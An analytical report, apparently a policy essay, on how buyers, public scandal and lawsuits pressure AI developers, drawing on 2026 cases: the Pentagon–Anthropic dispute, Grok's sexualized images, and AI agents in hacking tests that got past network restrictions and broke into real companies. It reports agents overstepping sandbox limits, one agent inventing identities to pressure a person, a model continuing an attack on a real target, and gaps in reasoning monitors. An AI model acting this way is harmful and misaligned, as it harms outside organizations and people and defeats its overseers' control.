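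Privacy raises a similar difficulty. Companies want suppliers to keep as little of their data as possible, which protects the companies from leaks but leaves the developer with less evidence of misuse. Anthropic gets even less of this evidence from Claude Gov, its version of Claude for national security customers. A monitor scores each prompt for risk, but it cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the prompts or the scores.

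Many buyers also choose a cheaper model over the best one. Tunguz examined OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many developers' models, and found that 84% of the text it handled went to models well below the state of the art. In one week of August 2026, six models carried 80% of the traffic at about a fortieth of Fable 5's price. These figures leave out customers who buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so they overstate the preference for cheap models. Still, a developer that spends months making a model safer has to recover the cost from buyers who have cheaper alternatives.

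### The Defense Department's demand for fewer limits

The US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, tried to use its position as a buyer to remove Anthropic's restrictions on Claude. Anthropic's terms barred the department from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025, during talks about a wider deployment, the department asked Anthropic to drop all usage restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On January 9, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services.

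Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and set a deadline of 5 p.m. on February 27. He said the department had many other suppliers that had "never raised" such concerns. Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. On March 3 Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that excludes a supplier on national security grounds.

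Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and the courts have split over them. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures on March 26 and struck down the designation under one law on August 27. In Washington, the D.C. Circuit appeals court declined on April 8 to pause the designation under the other, a 2018 procurement law (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). On September 25 it upheld that designation by two votes to one (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). The designation still stands, but on October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. On November 20, Morse wrote that the court probably would (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

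The department got most of what it wanted within a few months of ordinary negotiation. It did not get its way on the last two limits, even after imposing a penalty far larger than the contract. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Much of the threat came through other customers. More than a hundred companies told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it, and one partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year moved its work for the Food and Drug Administration to a competing model.

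An ordinary customer could have done little more than leave. Lin accepted that the department was free to choose another supplier, but found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing it in public. The appeals court majority held that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term that the department considered essential. The majority's account makes the dispute look much more like hard bargaining by a buyer, though on either account the buyer was asking for fewer limits.

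The department could get around Anthropic's refusal by buying elsewhere. OpenAI announced a deal with the department within hours of its break with Anthropic. The deal reportedly included its own "safety layer", which Amodei called "safety theater" in an internal memo. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting in the appeals court, warned that any replacement would have to accept the department's demands or risk the same label.

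The government remained interested in capable models despite the dispute. According to news reports that Lin cited, the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying Mythos Preview by April, while the litigation continued.

### How costly it is to leave

Several civilian agencies cut off Claude within a week of Trump's order, some on the same day. The Defense Department, which used it more deeply, allowed 180 days to remove it, long enough for about three new releases.

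Businesses tend to overestimate how quickly they can change AI supplier. *Nearly 3 in 4 enterprises say losing AI vendors would disrupt core* (Flanigan, 2026) reports a survey of 542 US executives for Zapier, which sells software for connecting to several AI suppliers and so benefits from worries about depending on one. Of these executives, 89% thought they could change supplier within a month. Two-thirds had tried to move between AI platforms, and 58% of those said the attempt failed or took much more effort than expected. *IBM reveals 71% of firms can't switch AI vendors* (Rallies) describes a separate IBM survey of 1,000 executives, 71% of whom considered it difficult to change their main supplier.

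VKTR, on the other hand, argues that companies can often change models with only a small adjustment to how their software sends requests. How hard it is depends on how a company uses the model. A company that uses one to summarize documents can redirect the requests quickly, but one whose staff have spent a year building procedures around the way one model responds has to test and repair each procedure. Flanigan also found that 29% of companies negotiate shorter or more flexible contracts and 44% use several suppliers at once. Both practices should make threats to leave more believable.

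AI developers' market shares can change substantially even when existing customers stay. Among companies buying AI for the first time, the share choosing OpenAI fell from 82% to 32% between March 2024 and February 2026, while the share choosing Anthropic rose from 13% to 65%, according to corporate card data in jingwho's *The Great AI Switching*. Over the same period, the share of Anthropic's customers who had previously used another provider fell from 78% to 34%. Much of Anthropic's growth therefore seems to have come from first-time buyers. The shift took about two years, during which developers released many models.

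Card data do not record why a company chose its supplier, but some surveys do. Morning Consult surveyed 3,003 US business decision makers in July for *The State of Enterprise AI* (2026). Among companies with at least 5,000 employees that had changed their AI arrangements in the past year, 49% gave better quality as a major reason, 48% gave security, privacy or data governance, and 22% gave lower cost. In an older survey by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, 46% of organizations changing models cited "security and safety", 44% cited price and 42% cited performance (quoted in Willison, 2024).

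These answers suggest that buyers care about safety, but mostly the kind that protects them, such as keeping their documents confidential. The categories do not show whether anyone left a developer because its models might help a stranger commit a crime. Tunguz's figures also suggest that price matters more in practice than in the survey answers.

Companies often change platforms by adding one. In Morning Consult's survey, 44% of the largest companies had added a platform in the past year, while only 5% had reduced their number. The survey also found that 36% might replace a main platform within twelve months. A developer's share of a customer's spending may therefore shrink without the developer losing the account, and the developer may never learn why. Some of the spending will also go to models that nobody can withdraw, since 45% of the largest companies expect to use open-source or self-hosted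 models more.

### Buyers who must defend their choices

On a hopeful view, business customers will gradually push AI developers to make their models safer. A hospital or bank has to justify its choice of supplier to its board and its regulators. If the model causes harm, the person who approved it will want to show test results, a record of past incidents and a way to shut the system off. Suppliers that can provide these will win contracts, and others will have to follow. In Morning Consult's survey, 73% of decision makers at the largest companies called legal, risk and compliance requirements very important, while 52% said the same of total cost. A company that has lost insurance cover for AI has even more reason to be careful.

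*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that every organization that uses AI, as well as every developer, state publicly who can stop a system and who answers for approving it. It calls for a named person, a date, a measurable number and a tested way to stop the system. This would strengthen pressure from customers, because a manager whose name is on the decision has a personal reason to question the supplier. It would work less well if buyers accepted a certificate and asked nothing further.

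The main objection is that buyers bear little of the harm that a frontier model can do to other people. If a criminal uses a model to break into a company, the company may have no contract with the developer, and the criminal may be satisfied with the product. Other buyers lose nothing, so they have no reason to leave. Kolt argues that developers lack incentives to prevent diffuse harm, and the same applies to their customers.

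Incidents in 2026 strengthened the objection. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that between May and July, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and tests got past network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engineers saw some of the unauthorized traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Customers had even less information, since no product had failed them and they did not know about the tests, so they could not act to stop them.

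Buyers' interests sometimes overlap with other people's. An agent that ignores its instructions may damage the buyer's own files before it reaches anyone else's, so buyers who demand reliable agents also protect outsiders. The overlap is much smaller for a model that follows instructions well and is very good at hacking, since security teams are paying partly for that skill. Buyers will take harm to outsiders into account once a court or an insurer can make them pay for it, so how soon they do depends on how fast the court or insurer acts.

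## Public scandal and damage to reputation

People harmed by a model they never paid for can't cancel a subscription, but if the story gets out, others can punish the developer. In the two main scandals of 2026, developers announced their first changes within about a week of the news, but the news itself took anywhere from a few days to eight months to come out.

### From incident to cost

News coverage harms a developer mainly by informing people who can act. Employees can resign, and experienced AI researchers are hard to replace. Investors can offer less for the company's shares, officials can open an inquiry or block a service, and customers can leave. Executives who expect any of these reactions may change the company's plans to avoid them.

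The evidence of pressure from staff rests mostly on the timing of departures. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI's head of safety systems, its head of ethics and two others who had led safety work had recently left by mid-August, four weeks after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company. The timing does not show that they left because of the incident. In September, a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the AI companies of "gambling with our lives", according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. Such resignations embarrass a developer, but they also remove some of the people most likely to argue internally for caution.

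Investors can push a developer towards caution or towards speed. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, while it was preparing to list its shares. A scandal just before a share sale could be expensive, but so could delaying a model when the company has promised so much money to suppliers.

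None of these people can respond to an incident they have not heard of, so noticing has two parts here. The developer or the victim has to discover what happened, and then somebody has to tell the public.

### Grok's sexualized images

Elon Musk's company xAI runs the chatbot Grok, which replies to users in public on the social network X. In late December 2025, X added a button for editing images with Grok, and users began telling Grok to undress women in photographs. By January 2, 2026, news agencies were reporting large numbers of these images, including some of children. That day, India's technology ministry gave X 72 hours to explain what it was doing about them.

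xAI's first restriction came on January 9, when it limited Grok's image tools on X to paying subscribers. People could still use them for free in the separate Grok app. Indonesia blocked Grok the next day, and Malaysia the day after that. On January 14, X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing for anyone, paying or not. It also said it would stop users from generating such images in places where they are illegal. The Philippines announced a block of its own that week. All three countries had restored access by early February, after the company promised better safeguards.

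The first restriction came seven days after the first wave of reports, and the second five days later. The second addressed the main complaint about the first, that xAI had turned the abuse into a paid feature. The national blocks probably helped, but Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, had also opened a formal investigation on January 12, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

A week is short compared with a two-month release interval, but it was long enough for Grok to produce a large number of sexualized images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million of them in eleven days around the turn of the year.

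After the restrictions, Grok's public account stopped posting sexualized images in large numbers, but the chatbot still made them in private. Nine Reuters reporters tested it with clothed photographs of themselves and their colleagues, and told it that the person in the picture had not consented. Grok produced sexualized images for 45 of 55 requests in mid-January, around the time of the second restriction, and for 29 of 43 in late January. Rival chatbots refused the same or nearly identical requests, so it was possible to build a chatbot that would refuse them.

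xAI had changed who could use the tool and which requests it would accept in public, and neither change needed a new model. The pressure eased once the images were harder to find. An EU ban on tools of this kind did not begin to apply until December 2026, eleven months after the first reports.

### Agents that got out of their tests

In 2026, models from four companies got out of hacking tests and into the systems of real organizations. Developers usually run these tests without the safeguards in the released product.

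An OpenAI agent first reached the internet without permission on May 26, according to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). One internal team noticed some of this activity in late May, but the leaders who later handled the response did not know how significant it was. On July 4 the agents overloaded an internal service and caused an outage. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day, closed some of the gaps and resumed testing. By July 8 the agents were online again, and over the following days they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

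Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced on July 16 that an AI agent had attacked it. OpenAI began its own audit after a security alert on July 19, and on July 20 it connected the alert to the intrusion. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible.

The alert came 54 days after the first unauthorized internet access, and the disclosure came two days later. The total of 56 days equals OpenAI's median interval between major releases. Most of the delay was avoidable. OpenAI had software that monitors models' written reasoning for dangerous behavior, but did not run it on these tests. The company estimates that the current version would have warned the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI used the investigation's findings to improve its monitoring.

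OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to start searching its own records two days later, on July 23. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 test runs that found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the first day of the search, identified all three incidents by the second day, notified the organizations on July 27 and published its account on July 30. Neither of the two organizations it had reached by then had noticed anything.

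In August, while collecting transcripts for METR to examine, Anthropic found a set that its first search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, reviewed 9.2 million of them more closely and found no other case as serious.

Meta confirmed a similar incident on August 5, according to CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*, or August 6, according to ABC News' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026). Google's models had broken into three companies in May. Google learned of this at the end of July and felt it did not have to tell the public, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Google confirmed the incidents in September, after the Wall Street Journal reported them, according to Kerns's *Gemini hacked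 multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (2026).

| Developer | Incident | Developer understood it | Public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | First internet access May 26; Hugging Face break-in from July 10 | July 20 | July 21 |
| Anthropic, first three | From April | July 24 | July 30 |
| Anthropic, fourth | January | August | September |
| Meta | Not stated | Not stated | August 5 or 6 |
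| Google | May | End of July | By September 19 |

Discovery was the longest stage in every case with known dates. OpenAI and Anthropic went public within about a week of understanding what had happened, except in Anthropic's fourth incident. Google took about seven weeks, somewhat less time than it had taken to discover its incident.

OpenAI's announcement probably also helped other companies discover their own incidents sooner, by prompting a series of checks that reached Google in under two weeks. The Anthropic, Meta and Google incidents all happened in tests run with the same outside firm, Irregular, which had left the test machines connected to the internet. Anthropic told Irregular about the problem on July 27, and Google heard about its own incidents within days. Without OpenAI's announcement, incidents that no victim had reported might have stayed hidden for much longer.

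At about the same time, the UK's AI Security Institute found that agents in its own tests had acted against real people and organizations online. One agent invented identities to pressure someone into approving malicious code. The institute contained the activity within about an hour of discovering it, ABC News reports.

### What developers choose to disclose

A developer often has the only complete record of an incident, so it largely decides what the public can react to. According to Kerns, Google's models reportedly retrieved no information from the systems they entered, which makes the company's silence easier to understand. But that silence kept officials, customers and other developers from judging the matter for seven weeks. OpenAI was also selective about what it disclosed. Collins (2026), in *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks*, reported that the company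 delayed disclosing a different incident while it was publicly dealing with the Hugging Face one.

Even a prompt disclosure can leave out the most embarrassing part. OpenAI said in its July 21 statement that its security team had discovered the activity internally, but it did not mention that another team had seen unauthorized internet access in late May. The people who wrote the statement may not have known. The early coverage was about a startlingly capable model, and the public did not learn of the missed warning until August 26.

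Anthropic also had to correct its first account. In July it described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, which had been told they were in a simulation and seemed to believe it. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models were biased toward believing this despite considerable evidence against it. In experiments, Claude Mythos 5 continued its attack even when researchers made the signs of a real target clearer, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims, and that it did so partly because it wanted to disclose quickly.

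The early version was probably still worth publishing. If Anthropic had waited until September to say anything, other developers could have run tests with the same fault for six more weeks. The drawback of early disclosure is that the public hears a milder explanation while interest is highest, and the correction comes later in a long technical document.

Three days after OpenAI's disclosure, AI executives were calling for more details, and the company gave no date for providing them, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI to provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defense and to release details of the hack for others to study. On August 26, OpenAI published a full technical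 report, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an independent one. The demands may have made these reports more thorough, but OpenAI had already promised further details in its first statement.

### Publicity and fatigue

A scandal does less damage to a developer when the same facts also advertise its product. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins said of OpenAI's disclosure, "It was very obviously a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second." A model that can break into a well-defended company is alarming but also impressive, and some security teams will want to buy it. xAI had no comparable benefit from the Grok images.

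Hutchins's criticism goes too far if it means that OpenAI gained from the whole affair. The company disclosed failures of its own monitoring and invited outside investigators to examine them, which it would be unlikely to do as marketing. But he may well be right about the first few days, when most people formed their impression.

There is less evidence for public fatigue. Within about a week of OpenAI's disclosure, Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* argued that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the disclosure implied. That sounds more like disbelief than fatigue, since OpenAI's was the first publicly known case of its kind. Fatigue is more plausible for the later cases. The fourth company to admit to something will generally suffer less than the first, even if its conduct was worse. Meta said that its model had acted "in a manner similar to previously-reported instances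 with other companies", which was accurate and also made the incident sound routine.

That gives a developer a reason to wait for a rival to go first. It also makes repeated incidents a poor guide to the pressure on developers. Officials may respond differently from the public, because a series of similar failures looks more like a matter for regulators than a single failure does. The European Commission, for example, questioned both OpenAI and Anthropic.

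### Staff who might speak

Employees can speed up disclosure by telling an outside evaluator, a journalist or an official what the company has not announced. They are less likely to do so if they think they will lose their jobs for it.

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that, according to the company, an investigation found the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three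 wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without seeing what the researchers sent and what the policies said. OpenAI has good reason to control sensitive information, because details of its models or its security could help a rival or an attacker. But a researcher who works with an outside evaluator has to share some of that information for the evaluation to be useful. The accounts could both be partly true, if the three researchers broke a rule that the company would have overlooked in a less awkward case.

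The effect on other employees depends little on who is right. An OpenAI employee with concerns about a model now knows that three colleagues lost their jobs in a dispute involving the evaluator METR, and may decide to say less. METR was one of the two groups that had investigated the Hugging Face incident for OpenAI weeks earlier, so the employees who go quiet could be those whose knowledge matters most in the next investigation.

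Employees sometimes speak bluntly in public and stay at the company. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's testing of its alignment methods, publicly put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. But giving an opinion about the future is safer for an employee than revealing what happened in internal tests. Anthropic has addressed that second risk more directly, with an agreement that lets its employees share confidential information with METR during the inquiry into the company's four incidents. Such written permission protects staff much better than a general assurance that they may speak up.

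### Settings, statements and training

xAI's changes were product settings. OpenAI's went deeper, into how the company trains and tests models before anyone outside can use them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes stricter isolation for risky experiments and monitoring of all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and testing that involves tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers. If it raises a serious alarm and staff cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI also paused some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold.

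These changes are expensive. Outside experts estimated that computing for the investigation alone cost $4 million to $15 million, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The delays to research probably cost much more.

It is less clear that scandal caused OpenAI to slow down. The company cites both the break-in and early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might have critical hacking ability. OpenAI told Axios that Astra had no part in the break-in (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026), so the model's release might have been delayed anyway. The first emergency restrictions on research are easier to attribute to the break-in, because OpenAI imposed them right afterward and did not reach its conclusion about Astra until August 7.

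The incident could also have forced changes without publicity. Agents had gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research systems, and any company would want to close that hole. Anthropic's response is better evidence that publicity matters. Anthropic had received no alarm and no complaint from a victim, and it began its search because a rival had gone public. Within a day of starting, it had stopped a whole category of tests. It later hardened its test environments, set requirements for outside testing firms and added checks for this kind of misbehavior to its pre-release testing.

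Newer Claude models also behave better. In a simulated version of the worst incident, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. Scandal probably contributed little to this improvement. Anthropic found that the biased reasoning behind the incident had been declining across its models for some time, and suspects that earlier changes to training caused the decline.

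Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed OpenAI's pause as a possible guide for handling future safety concerns. Axios cautioned that market pressure would help determine how long such efforts last. By October 23, eleven weeks after OpenAI said it was slowing Astra, it had released both Astra and another model. A delay of that length can still be useful if the company spends it fixing the problem, but most legislatures could not have acted in that time.

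In September, less than two months after OpenAI's disclosure, the heads of the leading companies began to say publicly that the pace was a problem. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the industry must improve its most advanced models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the direction but said the details still needed work. Rosenbacke and colleagues list the OpenAI incident and warnings from researchers inside the companies among the triggers for these concerns.

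Most of this was talk, and each executive could endorse a slowdown while waiting for the others to begin. But Amodei and Altman also made a promise that outsiders can check, committing Anthropic and OpenAI to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access. An evaluator with that access could notice unauthorized traffic in May instead of waiting for a press release in July. METR's inquiry at Anthropic is more limited, with an initial term of eight weeks, about the time between Anthropic's model releases, that both sides can agree to extend.

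## Lawsuits and the cost of expected liability

Lawsuits can make a developer pay for harm to people who never bought anything from it. A final judgment takes years, long enough for the developer to release ten or more models. But two AI companies announced changes within about a week of being sued. A developer may also act before anyone sues, if it expects a court would make it pay.

### From harm to appeal

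A civil suit in the United States begins when a plaintiff files a complaint, which sets out the harm, the laws the defendant allegedly broke and what the plaintiff wants. The defendant usually responds with a motion to dismiss. To decide it, the judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks whether they would be enough to win. If the suit survives, it moves to discovery, in which each side has to hand over documents and let the other question its witnesses under oath. If nobody disputes the facts that matter, a judge can then decide some or all of the case by summary judgment, without a trial. Most suits settle. Any still unresolved go to trial, and the loser can appeal.

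A developer may change its conduct at several of these steps. The filing brings publicity and shows other victims that they could sue too. Losing the motion to dismiss exposes the company's records. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) notes that a defendant can face extensive discovery into its design decisions and internal testing even if it eventually wins on the law. A settlement may include promises about future conduct. A judge can also issue an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it. A temporary one can come long before trial, but the plaintiff normally has to show that they will probably win and that money could not make up for the harm of waiting.

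In negligence cases, American rules of evidence generally stop a plaintiff from using a later repair to prove earlier carelessness. A developer being sued therefore has little reason to delay fixing its product for fear that the fix will look like an admission. California makes an exception for strict product liability, under which the plaintiff doesn't have to prove carelessness, so a fast fix is a little riskier there.

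Reaching a verdict takes a long time even when a case proceeds smoothly. Elon Musk sued OpenAI in federal court in August 2024, accusing it of putting profit ahead of AI safety. Twenty-one months later, in May 2026, the jury decided for OpenAI because Musk had sued too late. OpenAI released at least six major models in the meantime.

### Five suits compared

The table gives the first known change in the defendant's conduct after each filing, whether or not the suit caused it. The release counts include only the models already listed for OpenAI and Anthropic, so they are minimums.

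| Suit | Filed | First change | Months | Outcome | Months | Releases before outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | Oct 2024 | New protections for minors, announced the same day | 0 | Settled, Jan 2026 | 14.5 | – |
| Raine v. OpenAI | Aug 2025 | Parental controls, launched Sep 2025 | 1 | Unresolved in Oct 2026 | 14 so far | 7 |
| Bartz v. Anthropic | Aug 2024 | None known to its models | – | Settlement agreed Sep 2025, final approval Jul 2026 | 12.5 and 23 | 3 and 7 |
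| New York Times v. OpenAI and Microsoft | Dec 2023 | OpenAI kept deleted chats under a court order, May 2025 | 16.5 | Unresolved in Nov 2026 | 34 so far | 9 |
| Thomson Reuters v. ROSS | May 2020 | ROSS closed, Jan 2021 | 9 | Partial ruling Feb 2025, upheld Sep 2026 | 57 and 77 | – |

The cases against Character Technologies and ROSS matter because they came early and raise legal questions that also arise in suits against the largest companies. Neither company was a frontier developer, so their releases are not comparable to frontier releases.

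### Changes before any ruling

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI, after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become deeply attached to one of the company's chatbots. The company announced new protections for minors the day she filed. In January 2025 it asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that the constitutional right to free speech protects what a chatbot writes, according to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that the judge rejected that argument and let most of the claims go ahead. The ruling came in May 2025, seven months after the filing.

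Character Technologies made its largest change in late 2025, when it barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations. By then it also faced suits from other families and questions from federal officials, so Garcia's case was only one likely cause. The parties settled about six weeks after the ban took effect.

The case also influenced how other plaintiffs write their complaints. K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026) describes plaintiffs targeting a system's guardrails, default settings and marketing to frame the dispute as one about a defective product rather than speech. A developer can change all three without training a new model.

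Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI on August 26, 2025, four and a half months after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. They found long conversations with ChatGPT on his phone and alleged that the chatbot had encouraged him. A week later, OpenAI promised in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) to introduce parental controls within a month. On September 16, *Building towards age prediction* (2025) announced a system to estimate whether a user is under 18. OpenAI launched the parental controls on September 29, 34 days after the suit. Parents could set quiet hours, turn off features and receive an alert if the company saw signs that their child was in acute distress.

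The Raines had asked the court to order age checks, parental controls and alerts of this kind, which suggests the suit had an effect. But OpenAI wrote that it had begun work on tools for families earlier that year, and Eadicicco reported for CNN that the company had mentioned parental controls before it gave a date. The attorneys general of California and Delaware were also involved, according to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025). No court ordered these measures, but the suit probably sped up a feature that OpenAI would have released anyway.

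After the family sued, OpenAI launched the parental controls well within its two-month release interval. But the launch came 171 days after Adam's death, and OpenAI released o3 and GPT-5 in that time. The family noticed the problem quickly, so preparing a case took up most of the delay. The controls work only if a parent and a teenager link their accounts, and the teenager can unlink them at any time, though the parent is notified.

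### Changes that courts ordered or approved

The Bartz case led to a much larger payment but changed the product much less. Three authors sued Anthropic in August 2024 for copying their books without permission. On June 23, 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training Claude on books was fair use, a legal exception to copyright, but that building a library from pirated copies was not. In July he let the three authors represent everyone whose books were in that library. Less than two months later, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion.

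The case settled quickly largely because of how copyright law sets damages. A court can award between $750 and $150,000 for each work a defendant willfully copied, without proof of what the author lost. The library held roughly 480,000 eligible works, so the maximum was about $72 billion. If Anthropic thought there was even a 2% chance of losing that much, the expected loss alone made settling for $1.5 billion reasonable.

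The settlement required Anthropic to destroy the pirated files but not to retrain or withdraw any model. The company had begun to change how it obtained books before the suit. According to Alsup's ruling, it had grown uneasy about pirated books for legal reasons, and in February 2024 it hired someone to obtain books in other ways. It then bought and scanned millions of printed books. This looks like a response to expected liability, though an incomplete one, because Anthropic kept the pirated library.

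In the New York Times case, a court changed OpenAI's conduct well before any judgment. The newspaper sued in December 2023, alleging that OpenAI and Microsoft had trained models on its articles without permission. Law360's *Tremblay et al v. OpenAI, Inc. et al* records that in April 2025 a panel of judges moved the evidence-gathering for several such suits to one court in New York. In May the supervising judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had chosen to delete. The order took effect immediately and lasted until late September.

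The order to keep records burdened users' privacy and did nothing to make the model safer, but it shows that a court already handling a case can act within days. Given the right claim, a judge who can order a company to keep records could also order it to pause a feature.

Thomson Reuters's suit against ROSS Intelligence is the clearest example of a suit that changed a company long before a court decided it. ROSS, a small company, built a legal search engine to compete with Thomson Reuters's Westlaw. It trained the engine partly on about 25,000 memos whose writers had drawn on Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law. ROSS closed in January 2021, blaming the cost of the litigation. Four years later, the district judge ruled against it over 2,243 headnotes. By the time an appeals court agreed, Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross* described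 ROSS as defunct. The appeals court's decision was still an interim one and covered only part of the case.

The decision took more than six years and gives frontier developers only limited guidance. Montgomery-Reeves's opinion for the appeals court, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026), treats the case as an ordinary copyright dispute between competitors and notes that ROSS's system did not generate new text. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied the rule that nobody can own the wording of an idea that can be expressed in very few ways. A developer training a general model on millions of books can't tell from this case whether it would win a copyright suit.

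### When many people sue at once

More lawsuits increase the pressure to settle, but they can also delay the earliest cases. On February 3, 2026, a San Francisco judge grouped the Raines' case with eleven others against OpenAI, according to the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). OpenAI supported the grouping and the Raines opposed it. The judge paused all twelve cases and barred new discovery disputes until another judge could take charge. Grouping spares the courts from deciding the same questions twelve times, but it made the Raines, who had sued months before most of the other plaintiffs, wait for the later cases.

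Suits against social media companies give a rough idea of how long the ChatGPT cases could take. Courts began grouping the social media suits in 2022, and juries first found companies liable in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026). At the same pace, the ChatGPT cases would reach a first verdict in 2029 or 2030, and OpenAI would have made about twenty releases since the judge grouped them. The second wave of suits may go faster, since plaintiffs' lawyers can reuse arguments that worked against Meta.

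*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts thirteen new complaints against OpenAI on October 13 and 14, eight of them from states. The states mainly accuse the company of falsely claiming that its products were safe and of collecting children's data without proper consent. They also cite its admissions about the Hugging Face break-in, which it had disclosed 85 days earlier, and Iowa added a claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. Filing within 85 days is quick for a government, but a complaint is only the first step in a case.

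### What a future judgment costs today

Suppose a developer is about to release a model and has to decide whether to pay for an extra safeguard. The liability it can expect if it goes without is

expected cost = (probability of being held liable × damages) ÷ (1 + r)^t

where r is the yearly discount rate and t is the number of years until it pays. Discounting reflects the fact that money due later costs less today, because the company can invest it until then.

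Suppose, using invented numbers, that the release has a 10% chance of causing $1 billion in harm to outsiders, and a $30 million safeguard would remove the risk. The expected harm is $100 million, so the safeguard is well worth buying. If victims always won and the company paid at once, its expected cost would also be $100 million, and it would buy the safeguard. If it paid three years later and discounted at 8% a year, the expected cost would fall to $100 million ÷ 1.08³, or about $79 million, and it would still buy the safeguard. Delay alone would reduce the expected cost to $30 million only if it lasted almost sixteen years.

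The difficulty of winning a lawsuit and management turnover reduce the expected cost much more. Suppose the victims have only a 30% chance of finding out which model was involved, suing and proving their case. The company's probability of being held liable falls from 10% to 3%, and the discounted cost falls to $24 million, so the company saves money by skipping the safeguard. Suppose also that the manager who decides has a one in five chance of leaving each year and cares only about costs that arrive before leaving. The manager has a 51% chance (0.8³) of still being there after three years, so the cost as this manager sees it is $12 million.

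| What the decision takes into account | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Certain liability, paid at once | $100 million |
| Payment three years later, at 8% | $79 million |
| Also, a 30% chance that victims can prove their case | $24 million |
| Also, a 51% chance that the manager is still there | $12 million |

Courts can deter developers even when they are slow, because a developer that is confident it will have to pay in three years has nearly as much reason to be careful as one that will have to pay tomorrow. The delay matters more when a developer has misjudged the risk, because by the time a court corrects it, the developer will have long since replaced the model in question.

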